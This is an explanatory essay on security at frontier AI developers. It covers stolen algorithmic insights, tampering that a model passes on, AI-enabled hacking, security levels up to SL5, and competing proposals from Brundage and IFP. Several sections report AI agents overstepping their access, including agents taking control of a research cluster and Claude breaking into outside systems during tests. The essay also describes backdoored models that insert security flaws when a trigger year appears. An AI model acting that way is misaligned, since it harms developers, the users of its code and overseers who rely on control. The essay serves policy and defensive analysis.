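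A hundredfold gain over eleven years means that the computing power needed halves about every 20 months. At that rate or slower, a small laboratory that stole a year of insights would still need at least 66% of its usual computing power. A company with some of the world's largest clusters might save more than this average suggests.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate for companies that are catching up. It forecasts that the computing power needed to match an existing model will fall roughly twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A fall of that size would cut the $300 million run to $15 million. But followers presumably get much of that benefit legally, from published papers and released models.

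The basic calculation also assumes that the thief knew none of the stolen material. A rival that is four months behind already has most of a year's insights. Stealing the rest would only cut its bill from $300 million to about $212 million, and it would still have to pay engineers to make the methods work on its own machines. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out insights about steps after a model's main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

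### Tampering that a model passes on

An intruder who secretly changes a model could do more damage than one who copies it. Models write a growing share of their developers' code and help build their successors. If the developer cannot reliably detect the change, it can affect everything the model writes, and perhaps later models too, long after the intruder has gone.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites claims by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30% of their code, a share that has very probably risen since. Someone who tampered with such a model could, for example, give it a back door, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety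 training did not remove the behaviour.

Sceptics can reply that such a change would probably not last. Developers train new models on new data, and reviewers or automatic tests may catch faulty code. If each successor had a 50% chance of inheriting a back door, it would have only a 12.5% chance of surviving three generations. There also seems to be no public case of a back door passing from a frontier model to its successor.

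A tampered model that prepares training data or writes training code could put its back door into each new version. If that raised each version's chance of inheriting the back door to a hypothetical 90%, the chance of it surviving for three generations would be about 73%.

Thiergart thinks that the temptation to sabotage a rival will be greatest once models do much of the AI research, because progress might then be so fast that a developer that lost a few weeks could never catch up. Nobody has experienced that situation, so her argument is speculative, but developers already have a practical reason to worry about tampering. Limits on outgoing data make weights hard to steal, but they do not stop an attacker from sending bad data in, and training a model requires enormous amounts of incoming data.

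### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

Many lapses do no harm because nobody able to exploit them finds them in time. Capable models make it easier to search for mistakes and exploit them, so more of the mistakes people already make should lead to break-ins.

Hacktron and Cathedral have shown how quickly small teams with AI agents can get into large companies' systems. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

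Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Frontier developers can also defend themselves with models months ahead of anything a criminal can download.

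Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. IFP likewise expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they often have to evaluate the tools and get approval first. Attackers can also rent closed models, as Hacktron did, which reduces the developers' advantage.

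A frontier developer is still much better placed than a hospital, but whether it gains or loses from AI may depend on how fast its staff act on what the tools find. A company that cancels a leaked key within an hour may gain, while one that leaves the key working for years gives attackers more time to use their cheaper tools. Most of the keys GitGuardian retested had been left working for years.

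### AI systems as insiders

Developers give AI agents access to code, credentials and sometimes the machines that train new models, and agents occasionally use that access in ways nobody intended. An overly broad permission can therefore cause harm even if no thief finds it, as when OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should worry most about models that only their own staff use, because outsiders rarely examine them. Researchers have deliberately trained some of these models to deceive or cheat in order to study the behaviour. Such a model is useful in a sealed environment but dangerous in one with loose permissions.

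Someone could object that the agents in the 2026 incidents were not trying to harm their developers, and that the fault lies with the access the agents had rather than with the model, because ordinary access controls and clearer instructions might have prevented most of the damage.

That is a good reason to fix the access, but the damage did not depend on the agents' motives. Agents also have far more opportunities to misuse a permission than people do. In the hacking tests that Anthropic first reviewed, Claude broke into outside systems in about one run in 23,500, or about 43 in a million. The rate should be much lower in everyday work, which doesn't set agents to hacking with an open internet connection, but a large company may run its agents many millions of times.

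Ordinary controls may also become less effective as models get better at finding flaws in them. Thiergart doubts that any system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people. She still recommends strong containment, because it would give researchers time to look for a better solution.

### What maximum security would cost

Even someone who accepts all five arguments might not want every developer to adopt SL5, because strict security slows research. If a developer is six months ahead and its new security measures slow it down by a quarter, it does eighteen months' worth of work over the next two years. A rival working at the original pace does two years' worth in that time and catches up without stealing anything.

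Brundage thinks no company would accept a measure that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers into leaving for a competitor. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels would be very costly and would improve security. They disagreed about whether the improvement was worth it.

Safety research could suffer particularly badly. Many safety researchers need to retrain the most capable model, try to make it misbehave, or study the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. For a model with 100 layers and 10,000 of these numbers per layer, the full record for one token contains a million numbers, or 2 megabytes at two bytes per number. Under RAND's example for SL3, each researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, enough for the full record of 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

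Researchers could analyse the record inside the secure network and take out only their conclusions. But under the draft SL5 standard, only tested and signed code could run there, so they might have to wait for approval each time they changed the analysis. A researcher who now tries ten ideas in a day might try one or two.

Secrecy would also make outside checks such as METR's harder. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. Evaluators could work inside a secure building, but the public would have to trust people the developer or the government had approved.

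US AI policy was already rather secretive in 2026. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

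Strict security can also concentrate power. If only a few approved people may use or inspect the most capable model, few will be able to object when one of them misuses it. Monitoring designed to catch spies would also discourage employees from telling anyone about problems they see. The public knows about OpenAI's shared code repository, for example, largely because staff talked to reporters.

Supporters of strict security can answer that theft also shifts power, to the thief. A law could require independent inspectors and protect employees who report wrongdoing to them. But somebody would have to set up those protections along with the guards and isolated networks, and a company under pressure to stop theft might postpone them.

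### Whether anyone can keep a state out

The burdens of security would be hard to justify if the most capable states could get in anyway. Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that AI systems cannot be protected from such attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He does not share this view but considers it reasonable. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's Natanz uranium plant with Stuxnet, malware that reportedly cost around $1 billion, even though Iran had taken serious precautions.

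The Natanz attack suggests that a state could sabotage a model even in a secure data centre. It is weaker evidence about whether a state could steal the weights, because the attackers had to get a small program into a well-guarded site but did not have to bring terabytes of data out.

Leading developers do not appear close to stopping such attackers. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully" at that level (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026).

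Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the required level. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of security and uses AI in those layers, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek news site Newsit. This is consistent with the reported assessment, because a company can have several layers of security and still be at SL3.

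Security that cannot stop every state can still be worthwhile because it keeps out criminals and less capable governments, so fewer groups end up with a copy of the model. A state that steals a dangerous model also has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than building one. A rational rival would then build its own, although a state that wanted a model for a war might pay far more than the model's commercial value.

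### Brundage's middle position and a national SL5 programme

Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models, which are easier to guard than insights. He compares the weights to the private keys that secure much of the internet. Thieves could do billions of dollars of damage with some of these keys, and billions of people rely on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

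In his plan, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let only certain kinds of data through, and skilled teams would repeatedly try to break in. Governments and charities would pay for research that every developer could use, including chips that keep weights secret while running a model.

He expects most algorithmic insights to leak anyway. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, says in Mint's *AI national security threat* that an outsider can find out what a company is working on without stealing a model.

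IFP proposes a much larger effort, in which the White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint" to make SL5 available for any AI system that becomes important enough to need it.

| | Brundage | IFP |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Keep the weights of the most capable models inside their data centres | Be able to protect important AI systems from theft, tampering and sabotage at SL5 |
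| Algorithmic insights | Protect some for a while and accept that many will leak | Control access to them as well as to weights |
| Staff | Do not require clearances for everyone, because too many key staff are not US citizens | Develop new screening for staff with sensitive access, possibly with changes to employment law |
| Government's role | Support shared research and published designs | Lead the work, run tests that imitate foreign spies, and own the secure data centres |
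| Cost | No estimate | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres |

IFP argues that companies will not do enough on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state planted a back door for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security could also fall behind competitors that did not. IFP's proposal comes from people who helped create RAND's security levels and may therefore favour the highest one, but its argument about companies' incentives does not depend on those levels.

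The money rivals save by stealing insights could not justify the programme. Even if it cost $20 billion, near the bottom of "tens of billions", it would have to prevent about 100 thefts that each saved a rival $194 million to break even. The case for it depends on preventing wartime sabotage or the misuse of a very dangerous model, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what either would cost.

Brundage's plan is cheaper but leaves larger gaps. It would make it much harder to run a stolen model without its safeguards. But a well-equipped rival could still use stolen insights to catch up, and an intruder might still tamper with a model without moving its weights.

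The two proposals are compatible at first. IFP would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These sites could test the equipment Brundage wants. IFP says that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody would have to use them until a model needed them. The government could then decide on full-scale data centres once it knew what the pilots had cost and whether skilled attackers could break in.

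Some former officials and commentators want the government to do more than offer help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to The Free Press Journal. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions.

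Companies could start without waiting for the US government. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that they list every model in internal use, hold the riskiest to roughly SL4, and apply lighter controls to the rest. It also suggests asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work before imposing them.
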